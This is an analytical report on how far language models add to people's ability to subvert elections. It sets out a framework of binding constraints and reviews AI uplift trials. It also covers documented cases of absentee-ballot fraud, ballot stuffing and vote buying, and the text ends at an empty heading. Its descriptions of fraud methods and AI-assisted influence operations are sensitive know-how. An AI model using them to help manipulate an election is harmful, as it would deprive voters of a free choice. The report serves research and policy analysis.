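# How Much Language Models Help People Trying to Subvert Elections

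## What counts as subverting an election

To subvert an election is to change, block or overturn its result by illegitimate means, before, during or after the vote. Buying votes, pressuring officials and deceiving voters all count, and none is new. In *Electoral Corruption* (2011), the political scientist Sarah Birch notes that vote-buying and fraud occurred in Athens and Sparta 2,500 years ago.

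Language models, a recent addition to the tools, are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. This lets them write, translate, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching the web, entering the results in a spreadsheet and sending emails based on them. As safeguards, developers train models to refuse prohibited tasks, monitor how people use them and ban accounts that break the rules.

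A model can write a thousand posts in a minute, but this helps someone subvert an election only if they lacked posts. An attempt can also lack knowledge, organisation, persuasive force, reach (real voters who see a message and attend to it) or compliance (other people doing what the plan needs and keeping quiet about it). For example, writing text faster does little for a scheme that needs forty polling-station officials to lie.

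### The stages of an election

People have attacked elections at every stage, from the rules and registration through the campaign, voting, count and certification. *The Menu of Manipulation* (Schedler, 2002) gives examples for most of these stages. The rules determine who may run, who may vote and how votes become seats, and sitting presidents in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zambia used nationality clauses written to keep their most serious competitors from running. During registration, officials have illicitly added and deleted names on the voter rolls. During the campaign, incumbents have used state-run media to their own advantage and harassed private outlets into ignoring the opposition. During voting, local bosses of the PRI, Mexico's long-ruling party, used intimidation and vote buying. During the count, governing parties have padded vote totals. Opposition parties alleged some kind of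 fraud in at least half of the 81 protested elections that Schedler cites from the 1990s.

Certification is the step in which officials formally declare a count final. Protect Democracy's *What is election subversion?* (2023) recounts how Donald Trump and his allies pressed state officials and members of Congress to interfere with certification after the 2020 US presidential election. They failed, but others kept trying, and Marsden (2026) told Congress that the number of efforts to halt certification between 2021 and 2024 was unprecedented. *Local Colorado officials won’t certify midterms, showing denialism’s hold on GOP* (Hausmann, 2026), published in a Democratic-aligned outlet, reports that Republican members of canvass boards, the local bodies that sign off the count, refused to certify the 2026 midterms in six Colorado counties. The refusals changed no result, because most of the boards'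 members had already certified.

The six stages are a simplification. In her *Q & A* with Creative Associates International, Birch also lists drawing boundaries, nominating candidates and adjudicating disputes as opportunities for malpractice.

### Where the boundaries lie

Lawful campaigning and subversion both aim to change the result, but they use different means. A lawful campaign tries to persuade voters and leaves them free to refuse. Deception, such as a forged recording, counts as subversion even though voters who believe it have in a sense been persuaded, because it deprives them of the information they need to choose freely.

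Isolated fraud also falls outside the definition, because a person who votes twice commits a crime but almost never changes the result. How much fraud it takes to change a result depends on the margin and on where the votes are cast. In the 2020 US presidential election, about 45,000 votes across three states would have reversed the result, out of more than 150 million cast. People acting alone rarely commit fraud on that scale. Birch finds that electoral corruption takes considerable logistical organisation and the collusion of many actors in different parts of the political system. She also warns that incompetence, small budgets and bad luck cause many of the same problems, so such problems are poor evidence that an election was stolen.

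Sources disagree about how to separate election subversion from voter suppression, which uses laws and rules to make voting harder. Democracy Docket's *Election Subversion Is the New Voter Suppression* separates them by stage, with suppression keeping people from casting ballots and subversion concerning what happens to the ballots afterwards. Protect Democracy calls them "two sides of the same coin" because both are attempts to win by changing the rules rather than by persuading voters.

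Legal scholars disagree about whether lawful conduct can be subversion. In *Election Law and Election Subversion*, Manheim (2022) limits the term to exploiting a breakdown in the rule of law to install a candidate in office. This definition covers an official who knowingly misreports the tallies. It also covers a legislature that purports to appoint electors against the popular vote days before Congress counts the electoral votes, because no plausible reading of the law permits it. It excludes lawful conduct, however much that conduct harms an election, and seizures of power that make no pretence of legality. Manheim keeps the definition narrow because almost nobody committed to the rule of law defends the conduct it covers, so discussion can go straight to remedies.

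Bulman-Pozen and Seifter (2022), in *Countering the New Election Subversion*, expect the worst danger to come from measures such as sham audits, new criminal offences aimed at the people who run elections, and state bills that give legislators power to reject the voters' will. Manheim agrees that these measures make subversion easier and more likely, but does not count them as subversion.

An act can be legal and still subvert an election. An incumbent who controls the legislature can make a great deal legal, including a nationality clause written to exclude one rival. But if every self-serving rule counted as subversion, every country would be subverting its elections all the time. Birch offers a usable middle position. She observes that virtually all states manipulate their electoral rules to some extent, and that this becomes corruption when it seriously distorts the level playing field,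 as when candidacy rules shut out certain political forces or the franchise excludes large parts of the adult population.

That bar is high, as an example from *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins* (Grimmer and Hersh, 2024) shows. Grimmer and Hersh imagine a state that has just split 51 to 49 for the Democrats. Its Republican legislature then passes a law that burdens 4 percent of the electorate, a group that votes 60 percent Democratic, and turnout in the group falls by 3 percentage points. With a million eligible voters, the law deters 720 Democratic voters and 480 Republican ones, a net Republican gain of 240 votes. If everyone else votes, the Democrats' lead is about 20,000. Grimmer and Hersh also review the research on real American laws, from voter identification to postal voting, and find that these laws likewise affect small groups, change turnout little and target partisans imprecisely.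 In their view, the laws that should cause alarm are those that heavily burden a large and politically uniform group.

Their calculation covers only laws that affect results through turnout, and it leaves out gerrymandering. It doesn't weaken Bulman-Pozen and Seifter's main worry, because a legislature that can discard a result doesn't need to deter voters. The definition of election subversion that best fits both arguments excludes a typical identification requirement, whatever else may be wrong with it. It includes a candidacy rule that removes the main rival, and also throwing out a valid count, even under a statute written to allow it.

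### Classifications of subversion

The literature classifies these methods in several ways. Birch's book *Electoral Malpractice* (2011) sorts them by whether the manipulator tampers with the rules, the voters' choice, or the administration of the vote. Manipulators can tamper with vote choice by distorting what voters want, through deceptive campaigning, illegal overspending, the use of state resources or severe media bias, or by using payments or threats to change what voters do at the polling station without changing what they want. Tampering with administration includes ballot-box stuffing, false reporting of the count, and less obvious measures such as opening too few polling places where the opposition is strong.

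Richard Hasen, an American election-law scholar writing after 2020 about the United States, classifies election subversion by who overrides the voters. State legislatures may usurp the choice of president, election officials may break laws or norms in running the vote or counting it, and private people may use violence or disruption to stop the voting, the counting or the winner from taking office. Hasen thought subversion by legislatures was by far the most likely in the near term. In a passage that Bulman-Pozen and Seifter quote, he said it would take the form of a "respectable bloodless coup" resting on technical legal arguments.

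The two schemes give very different weight to deceptive messages to voters, the activity people most readily associate with language models. These messages clearly fit in Birch's scheme, but they are only part of one of its three categories. Hasen doesn't treat them as a separate avenue. In his account, false claims matter because they give legislators a pretext or move officials and crowds to act, but someone still has to override the vote.

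Later researchers took the idea that manipulators choose among substitutes from Schedler's title, the "menu of manipulation". He describes democratic choice as a chain that fails if any link breaks, so a ruler who wants to escape defeat need break only one. If the tactics are interchangeable, he suggests, the use of some should rise as the use of others falls, like the tubes of a pipe organ. Mexico seemed to fit this pattern. The PRI relied on fraud in the early 1980s, shifted to its advantages in money and media as reforms made fraud harder, and finally turned to the intimidation and vote buying already mentioned, which were mostly ineffective. Schedler did not know whether other countries would follow the same sequence, and he raised substitution between tactics as a question.

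Judging any new tool for manipulating elections requires asking whether people use it in place of other methods. Birch argues in *Electoral Malpractice* that whether leaders rig elections depends largely on what they would lose by doing so, above all legitimacy. A language model makes some methods of manipulation easier and leaves others as hard as before. A manipulator may respond by using the easier methods more and other methods less, in which case the number of fake posts rises without any increase in stolen elections.

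### Who makes the attempt

How much a model helps also depends on what its user already has. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more an actor achieves with the model than with the best alternative.

A ruling party usually starts with the most resources. Schedler describes incumbents who can draw on public funds, favourable coverage and the whole apparatus of the state, and many of them can also write the rules. A local political machine has less legal power but more people. Its brokers know their neighbourhoods and deliver voters to a party in return for money or favours.

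Foreign states have money, professional staff and distance from the target country's police, but they seldom have anyone inside the polling stations. A firm for hire has trained operatives and experience from earlier jobs, and its client pays it and sets its goal. A lone individual has time, a computer and whatever they can learn.

In theory, the individual has the most to gain, since a model can do some of the planning and writing that the others employ staff to do. A ruling party can order that work from a ministry. But the party also has officials who depend on it for their jobs, and a model's writing can't give an individual such officials.

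### Two hard cases

Lawful campaigns commonly run attack ads made with AI without saying so. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that $137 million was spent on 220 AI-generated ads in the US midterm campaign through 11 October 2026, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported that most such ads did not tell voters they were made with AI. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, highlights images of defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

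Whether a political deepfake is legal depends on the state and on how close the election is. At the end of June 2026 no federal statute covered such ads. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) counted more than 30 states with some rule, while Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) counted 29 that August. Most of these laws require a disclosure rather than ban the ad, as WashU Law's *Political Media* explains, and many apply only in roughly the last 60 to 120 days before an election. Maryland bans political deepfakes all year, while courts have struck down laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds. Texas makes a deceptive deepfake video a crime within 30 days of an election if its maker means to harm a candidate or sway the outcome. A Republican deepfake of the Texas Democrat James Talarico ran in March 2026, outside that window, and so broke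 no rule, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* (2026).

An AI-made ad therefore counts as subversion when it fabricates words or acts, presents them as a record of what the opponent said or did, and does so to win votes from people who believe it. Birch's category of deceptive campaigning covers that ad whoever pays for it, and a campaign's legal standing does not excuse it. A missing label does not settle the question. An undisclosed ad that exaggerates, mocks or illustrates is still campaigning, though it breaks a disclosure rule where a state requires a label. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) reported that Oregon officials were investigating a possible breach of that kind in July 2026, over one of a former congressional candidate's outlandish videos about his rivals. Many ads will be hard to classify,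 as many misleading ads were before AI.

A foreign government that openly endorses a candidate is not subverting the election, even though many voters will resent the endorsement and it may move some votes. Voters know who is speaking and can discount the advice, and the government has not interfered with the rules, the voter rolls or the count. The endorsement is also not an influence operation, which is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. It would become subversion if the government paid for a thousand invented local citizens to repeat the endorsement. It would also be subversion if the government threatened to punish the country for electing someone else, because voters under that kind of pressure are no longer expressing a free preference.

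## What uplift means and how to find the limiting resource

Measuring uplift requires a baseline, meaning what the same actor would have achieved without the model. The baseline is rarely zero, because someone without a model can still use a search engine, hire a copywriter or buy scheduling software. If a campaign office writes 200 leaflets a week with a model and could have written 150 by hiring a temp, the uplift is 50 leaflets a week. Uplift can also be negative, for instance if the model gets the polling date wrong and nobody checks.

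*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, lists several other uses of the word "uplift." The think tank RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for a model's help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model, with no human involved. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, uses it for changes in scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and makes no claim about human capability.

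The guidelines recommend avoiding the word "uplift" because it assumes an improvement before anyone has measured one. They recommend naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead. An election claim might then be: "Access to model X raised the number of accurate voting guides that untrained volunteers wrote in a day, compared with volunteers who had only a search engine." The word is probably too well established to drop, but a claim about uplift is hard to check if it leaves out any of these four details.

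Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift more loosely, as the boost in capability from AI, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", judged by speed, scale and depth. The report covers misuse that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The three criteria come from the chapter on hacking, where they work fairly well because a faster break-in that reaches more victims usually does more harm. They suit elections less well, because a hundredfold increase in posts counts as a gain in scale even if nobody reads them. For influence operations, Anthropic uses the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts.

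The amount of uplift a study finds can depend on its baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses whether Beam, a model that anyone can download, adds risk beyond what comparable open models already pose. In its small trial of bioweapon planning, the comparison group used one of those models, Kimi K3, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. That comparison makes sense for deciding whether to release one more model. It is little help in judging the overall effect of language models, because negligible increases from one model to the next can add up to a large one. To judge how models have changed the risk to elections, the baseline has to be an actor without a language model.

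### Capability, use and harm

A model can be very capable and still provide no uplift. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) tested whether models would follow instructions to write such content, and whether people could tell the results from human writing. Both tests concern the quality and supply of text. An organisation that employs good writers could already produce convincing text without a model.

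Heavy use doesn't establish harm either. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write for them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement. Claude probably helped the agency publish much more, since hiring writers in 20 languages is expensive. But if hardly anyone read the articles, they changed almost no votes.

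Harm can also occur without uplift. If a ruling party steals an election and uses a model to draft memos that its clerks would otherwise have written, the harm is enormous, but the model contributed almost nothing to it.

### The binding constraint

Whether extra output turns into extra votes depends on what else the actor is short of. Suppose that a scheme needs several resources in fixed proportions, so that no amount of one makes up for a lack of another. The number of votes it can change is then

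V = min(resource held ÷ resource needed per vote),

where the minimum runs over all the resources. The resource with the smallest ratio is the binding constraint. Economists use the same formula for a factory that needs one engine and four wheels for every car.

In a hypothetical scheme, altering 1,000 votes takes 40 hours of planning and 10 complicit officials. An actor with 4,000 hours and 30 officials has enough hours for 100,000 votes but only enough officials for 3,000. A model that makes planning ten times as fast would in effect give the actor 40,000 hours, enough for a million votes, but the limit would still be 3,000. The actor needed only 120 of the original 4,000 hours to reach that limit, whereas one more official would have added 100 votes.

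A different actor might have 300 officials but only 40 hours. The hours limit this actor to 1,000 votes, and the same tenfold gain raises that limit to 10,000. The model's uplift is therefore zero votes for the first actor and 9,000 for the second. A hundredfold gain in hours would be enough for 100,000 votes, but having only 300 officials would limit the second actor to 30,000.

| Officials | Hours of planning | Votes the hours allow | Votes the officials allow | Cap |
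|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 300 | 40 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 400 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Even the cap of 3,000 can change the result of a close race, since moving 3,000 votes from one candidate to the other overturns a lead of less than 6,000.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of how AI affects biological risk, also finds that how much AI helps depends on who is using it. Lone actors gain information but still lack the expertise and means to act on it, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to use it. States gain proportionally less because they are already highly capable, though a modest improvement may matter more in their hands. Insiders can get around verification and monitoring, which makes a model's safeguards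 less effective against them. The nearest equivalent to an insider in an election is an official who already has access to the count and needs very little from a model.

The formula is simplified in that it treats all officials as interchangeable, although thirty in safe districts may matter less than two in a close one. Using it also requires figures for how much of each resource a vote takes, and those have to come from the record of past attempts.

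### When one resource can replace another

A model helps least when resources must be used in fixed proportions. Suppose instead that the first actor, with 4,000 hours and 30 officials, has a second method available, which takes 2,000 hours of planning per 1,000 votes but only 5 officials. If the actor splits the work between the two methods to use up both resources, it can reach just under 4,000 votes. With ten times as many hours, it could use the second method throughout and reach 6,000. The extra hours add votes because planning can partly replace officials. At 6,000 votes, all 30 officials are in use, so more hours add no votes.

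Writing is the clearest case of substitution, since a model can do much of what a hired writer does. An operation with $10,000 that pays $20 an article can buy 500 articles. If a model cuts the price to $1, the same money buys 10,000. But if the operation's accounts can put only 600 articles in front of real readers, the number of articles with readers rises by only a fifth, because the limiting resource is now reach instead of writing.

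So an argument that models increase risk has to show both that they make some task much cheaper and that this task was what held the actor back, or can substitute for whatever did.

### How biologists have measured uplift

Research on biological weapons has the best-developed methods for measuring uplift, because people fear that a model could help an amateur make such a weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had no experience of laboratory biology. The task took about three days and involved putting a gene into bacteria and getting them to produce a protein. Five people could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. Three of the five with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of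 the five without it.

Groups this small could easily show a gap like that by chance, and experts helped people who got stuck. The pilot is more useful for its distinction between knowing what to do and being able to do it. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio, volunteers frequently got instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together mimic the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2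 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks.

The people with models did get further through the tasks. They had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that their chance of success on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the internet group. The 95 percent interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a ratio of 1, or no effect.

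Studies of on-screen work have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent among novices with only the internet to over 17 percent among those with models, a little more than a threefold increase. The researchers reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The design was weaker than a full randomised trial because ten of the participants alternated between the two conditions in a set order. The models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices did not make full use of the models' capability.

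Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks for *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with. The team had defined material uplift in advance as a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. The biological plans did not, even though experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19 percent of cases. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are forecasts of success.

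*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against comparing written tests and laboratory work directly, and these studies also differ in their participants, tasks and measures, so we can't conclude from them that the large gains on written tests disappear in the laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues is more informative on its own. Participants with models advanced further but didn't finish more often, as we would expect if they were limited by something the models couldn't supply. But only nine people finished across both groups, so the trial could also have missed a real difference in completion rates.

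The methods used in these studies apply to elections, but the effect sizes don't, and most of the models involved are more than a year old. A good trial gives its control group internet access, sets its threshold in advance, tracks progress step by step, and tests people on both planning and doing the task. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that search engines now include AI answers, so a control group may get AI help without asking for it. It also warns that participants can use a chatbot after hours or compare notes, and that incentives may greatly affect how well they perform.

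The analogy is limited because a novice's success in a laboratory depends mostly on her own skill, whereas the scheme with thirty officials depends on other people, who can refuse or go to the police. A trial can have a novice attempt laboratory work, but no ethics board would let it test whether she can persuade real officials to falsify a count.

### The missing election trial

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which novices carry out an election influence task with and without a model. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes the nearest thing, a student competition. Over four weeks, 108 teams from 18 Australian universities built bots to influence a fictional presidential election on a made-up social network. The voters were 4,000 simulated citizens, also run by language models. The teams' bots produced about seven million posts, some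 60 percent of everything on the platform.

*Inside the cyber competition that trains students* (Mackey-Laws, 2025), an account from the university that ran the competition, reports that the teams swung the simulated election result by almost two percentage points. No team had to work without AI, so the swing doesn't measure uplift. The teams were also divided evenly between the two candidates, so much of their effort may have cancelled out. About 89 percent of the students surveyed had technical backgrounds, so they are poor stand-ins for ordinary novices.

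*Sword and Shield* (2025) reports another game, in which non-professionals played disinformers who used language models, because real disinformers "are not practically available". The game was designed to map possible uses of the models, not to measure how much they helped.

Researchers could test at least part of the problem in a trial. They could give one set of teams a model, give another set a search engine and money to hire writers, and compare how many consenting adults each reached or persuaded on a closed platform. This would measure uplift in organisation, persuasion and some aspects of reach, but not compliance.

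### What other evidence can stand in for a trial

Threat reports, in which developers describe the misuse they have caught, are the best evidence of what real operators try to do with models, but they are a poor guide to how many operators there are. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of persuasion by models, notes that reported cases are a lower bound, because developers may not detect or report every incident and people can run models on their own machines without monitoring. Anthropic's published cases also probably make misuse look more inventive than it usually is, because the company chose the most notable and novel ones.

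Threat reports also lack a baseline. Anthropic judges that Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude for planning that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. That may be right, but one of those operations already had dozens of activists repackaging official material, so it is unclear how much of the work would have been done without Claude. Evidence about results is thinner still, since Anthropic cannot itself observe an operation after it goes live. Most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement, but that may be partly because it had shut down several of the operations before they could build an audience.

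Simulations can show what would have happened without a campaign, which no real election can. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social platform with up to 100,000 AI agents and compared campaigns on it with matched runs that had no campaign operators. But the researchers set in advance the rule that determines how far a post can move a simulated citizen, so the size of the effect depends on their assumptions, and they state that it doesn't estimate real-world persuasion. The comparison also shows only what a campaign adds, not what a model adds to a campaign. Measuring that would take a further run with human operators working without AI.

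Persuasion experiments on real people can estimate the effect of one step in a campaign, that of a message on someone who has read it. One study in *Science* tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 participants in the UK, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Such experiments tend to overstate what a campaign could achieve, because the researchers supply the audience and usually measure attitudes soon afterwards rather than votes on election day. Many also compare a model's message with no message, which measures persuasion but not uplift over a human writer.

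*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, cites a large study in which a single message from a model shifted policy attitudes by about 6 percentage points. Suppose a campaign's message had the same effect on the people who read it, and every change of attitude became a vote. If one voter in a thousand read the message in an electorate of one million, the campaign would gain about 60 votes.

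## What past attempts to steal or buy elections needed

Investigators and researchers have documented a handful of attempts in enough detail to roughly estimate the people, money and access involved. The organisers of these attempts ranged from a contractor working in two rural American counties to a sitting US president.

### Absentee ballots in North Carolina, 2018

In November 2018 the Republican Mark Harris led the Democrat Dan McCready by 905 votes, out of about 283,000, in North Carolina's 9th congressional district. The North Carolina State Board of Elections refused to certify the result, held a four-day hearing and ordered a new election. It published its findings in *Investigation of Election Irregularities Affecting Counties Within the 9th Congressional District* (2019). Harris had hired a local operative, McCrae Dowless, to run a programme for absentee ballots, which voters request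 in advance and return by post. Dowless paid workers in cash to collect request forms and later, illegally, the ballots themselves. The board found that some request forms were forged, that workers signed as witnesses to votes they had not seen, and that they sometimes filled in blank ballots.

Dowless and his workers submitted at least 788 request forms in Bladen County and at least 231 in Robeson County, although the campaign's consultant put the Robeson number at 449 in an email. The board didn't give the total number of workers, but it identified at least four besides Dowless, so the operation probably collected no more than about 250 forms per person.

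Not every form represents a stolen vote, since some of these voters would have supported Harris anyway. Missing ballots provide another estimate of the damage. In the two counties, 1,169 people requested an absentee ballot and then did not vote. At the 10 percent rate found elsewhere in the district, the number would have been about 360. The excess of roughly 800 is a little smaller than Harris's lead, and hurricane damage may account for part of it. The board concluded that it could not determine the exact number of affected ballots and did not have to, because state law allows a new election when irregularities taint the whole result.

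The campaign's consulting firm paid Dowless $131,376 between July 2017 and November 2018, including $83,694 for the general election. The general election payment comes to about $82 for each of the 1,019 forms in the board's minimum count, but it also covered his fee, an office, yard signs and people to work outside polling stations. The workers earned far less, at first $150 for every 50 request forms and $125 for every 50 ballots. Voters were more reluctant to hand over a ballot than to sign a form, so Dowless switched to paying workers a flat rate of about $200 a week. According to Harris's son, Dowless had offered the candidate gold, silver and bronze plans, which differed in how many people he would deploy.

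The scheme depended on voters opening the door to someone they trusted, and it didn't need a complicit election official. One woman testified that she gave two workers her blank ballot because Dowless usually helped her with it and she didn't know much about politics.

The operation was visible in the absentee results. Harris won 61 percent of the absentee vote in Bladen County, while McCready won 61 percent of it across the district. In the 2016 Republican primary, Dowless worked for another candidate, who received 221 of Bladen's 226 absentee votes. Harris's son warned him about this pattern before Harris hired Dowless, and the state board had already referred allegations from 2016 to prosecutors. Suspicion alone did not stop the operation, which went on for another two years. Several workers eventually described it to investigators.

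A different Republican won the new election in September 2019. Chapelboro's *New US House election in NC to be held on Sept. 10* reports that a grand jury indicted Dowless over both the 2016 and 2018 elections. He died in 2022 before standing trial on those charges.

### Ballot fraud in Moscow, 2011

Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011 is one of the few for which researchers have measured fraud by experiment. Ruben Enikolopov and four co-authors worked with Citizen Observer, a Russian organisation that had trained more than 500 volunteers. FREE Policy Briefs' *Accountability in Russia* (2012) explains that they selected every 25th polling station within each of Moscow's electoral districts, 185 in all. They had enough volunteers for 156 of these, and the city had 3,164 ordinary stations. Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013)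 adds that the organisers kept the choice of stations secret, even from the observers, until the last possible moment.

The researchers could attribute a gap between observed and unobserved stations to the observers because the selection had nothing to do with local politics. Where observers were present, the ruling party United Russia's vote share was 10.8 percentage points lower and turnout was 6.5 points lower. Ballot stuffing would produce both gaps, because it adds ballots for one party that no voter cast.

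The estimate amounts to at least 635,000 votes. It assumes that the observers prevented all fraud at their stations, which they clearly didn't. They reported serious violations at 43 stations and could not get a copy of the official count at 38 others, and many commissions removed observers before the end. Using only the 75 stations without serious violations as the honest benchmark raises the estimate to 1,090,000 votes, or 21 percentage points. The researchers considered this figure more realistic but less rigorous. Those 75 stations were no longer a random sample, and if they would have had less fraud than average even without observers, the higher figure overstates the fraud.

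The two estimates average about 200 and 345 votes per ordinary polling station, but the fraud was probably uneven. At stations without observers, United Russia's results clustered around 25 percent and 55 percent, which suggests that some commissions cheated heavily while others barely cheated. Nobody has counted the people who took part. As an illustration, five people at every station would make nearly 16,000 participants, each responsible for 40 to 70 votes.

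So many people could take part only because the authorities controlled the commissions that ran the polling stations. The fraud also worked, in that United Russia kept its parliamentary majority. The party would have lost that majority if its vote had been 5 points lower nationwide, according to Princeton University, but the Moscow result can't be applied to the whole country. Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016, *Election observer effects*) randomly assigned 768 observers in 21 Russian cities during the same election and found only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote. Either there was less fraud in those cities or the observers did less to deter it.

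Hundreds of thousands of Muscovites joined protests that winter, and in the March 2012 presidential election the official count in Moscow nearly matched the observers' count, but the two differed in St Petersburg. Another FREE Policy Brief compared signed counts from 269 polling stations there with the official results, and estimated Vladimir Putin's true share at 50 percent rather than the official 65. It attributed the gap to the territorial commissions, which combine the counts from many stations.

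Fraud at the territorial commissions needs far fewer people than fraud at polling stations. Russia had 2,579 territorial commissions and more than 95,000 precinct ones (Zakharov 2012, *2011 Russian legislative elections*). But every honest polling station then holds a signed document that contradicts the official total, so the fraud is easy to expose and works only if nobody with authority acts on the evidence.

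### Vote buying in Moldova, 2024 and 2025

On 20 October 2024 Moldovans voted in the first round of a presidential election and in a referendum on writing the goal of EU membership into the constitution. Police accused Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman with ties to Russia, of sending $39 million to Moldova in September and October to bribe voters (Tanas, 2024, *Moldovan police say pro-Russian tycoon Shor channelled $39 million to bribe voters*). Shor denies wrongdoing. Police identified 138,000 recipients (Euromaidan Press, *Russia-based oligarch funneled $39 million into vote-buying scheme in Moldova*). The money arrived through PSB, a Russian bank under international sanctions, or by courier.

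The average is about $283 per identified recipient. But Radio Moldova reported that a court found two women had offered voters 2,400 lei each, or about $135. Part of the difference may be pay for recruiters, and some recipients passed money on. *Voter Buying* (2016), a study of people paid to register and vote somewhere they don't live, cites even lower payments of about $75 in Mexico and $11 in the Philippines in 2013.

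How many votes the money was meant to buy is less clear. President Maia Sandu said criminal groups had tried to buy 300,000, which bne IntelliNews' *Russia allegedly spent $39mn to buy votes in Moldova* equates to about 20 percent of those who voted. DW reports an estimate that each of the 138,000 people who used the payment app involved two to four others, mostly relatives. That would total 414,000 to 690,000 people, equal to as much as 46 percent of the number who voted. The estimate is probably too high, unless many of the relatives were children or adults who didn't vote.

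The number of organisers is also unclear. Police said more than 520 people were involved, but other coverage describes about 500 people fined for accepting money, so the police figure may include paid voters and can't be used as a count of organisers. Kyiv Post reported that Shor's associates recruited 70,000 sympathisers to vote for a particular candidate in exchange for money, but that is also a count of voters.

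The scheme defeated neither Sandu nor the referendum. Sandu won 42 percent in the first round, the Kyiv Independent reported, and then won the run-off. The referendum passed by about 10,500 votes, so it would have failed if some 5,300 more people, fewer than one in 25 of the recipients police identified, had switched from yes to no. A payment changes the result only if the recipient would otherwise have voted differently, so many recipients must have ignored their instructions, stayed at home or already opposed EU membership.

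Money sent to more than 100,000 people through a bank is very hard to hide, and police raided suspected organisers before the vote. Police later registered more than 30,000 vote-selling offences between April and 12 September 2025, according to Radio Moldova. Many of the fines concerned the 2024 votes, and most of the appeals were still undecided.

Vote buying resumed before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Moldpres' *Moldovan law-enforcers make 46 searches in voters' corruption case; one person detained* reports that investigators in one case carried out 46 searches and alleged that Shor's network had again paid people through PSB's app. Observers from the OSCE, a European security organisation that monitors elections, considered reports of extensive vote buying credible despite the police work. Sandu's party still won an absolute majority. Euromaidan Press' *Moldova stays European*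 (2025) attributes the win to the arrests of coordinators, the freezing of bank accounts and high pro-EU turnout. It puts the cost of Russia's interference at $180 million, but that figure also covers disinformation and protests, so it isn't comparable with the $39 million of 2024.

### Employers as brokers in Russia

Employers have leverage over voters that party activists lack. *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout* (Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi, 2019) describes framing experiments in Russia and Venezuela that gave survey respondents the same scenario but varied who asked people to vote. In both countries, respondents reacted more strongly to an appeal from their boss than to one from a party activist. Frye and his co-authors attribute this to the boss's control over jobs and to workplace social networks, which make employees easy to reach.

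The experiments compare two kinds of broker and don't count votes, so they can't show how much employers have changed a real result. An employer's reminder to vote also isn't subversion unless it comes with a threat or a bribe.

Pressure of this kind costs the organisers little, because the people applying it are already on the payroll. But by 2026 organisers in Russia were finding voters harder to mobilise, even with the state's whole administrative apparatus available. Meduza's *The Kremlin is sending mobilizers to psychology classes to help boost turnout* (2026) quotes a political strategist who says that school vice principals, deputy chief physicians and personnel departments used to be enough to secure turnout. By August 2026, training for workplace mobilisers, previously limited to certain regions and companies, had become widespread across the country. Strategists who work with the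 authorities attributed this to voters' apathy and United Russia's falling approval, down from 37 to 33 percent in the latest poll.

### Overturning the 2020 US result

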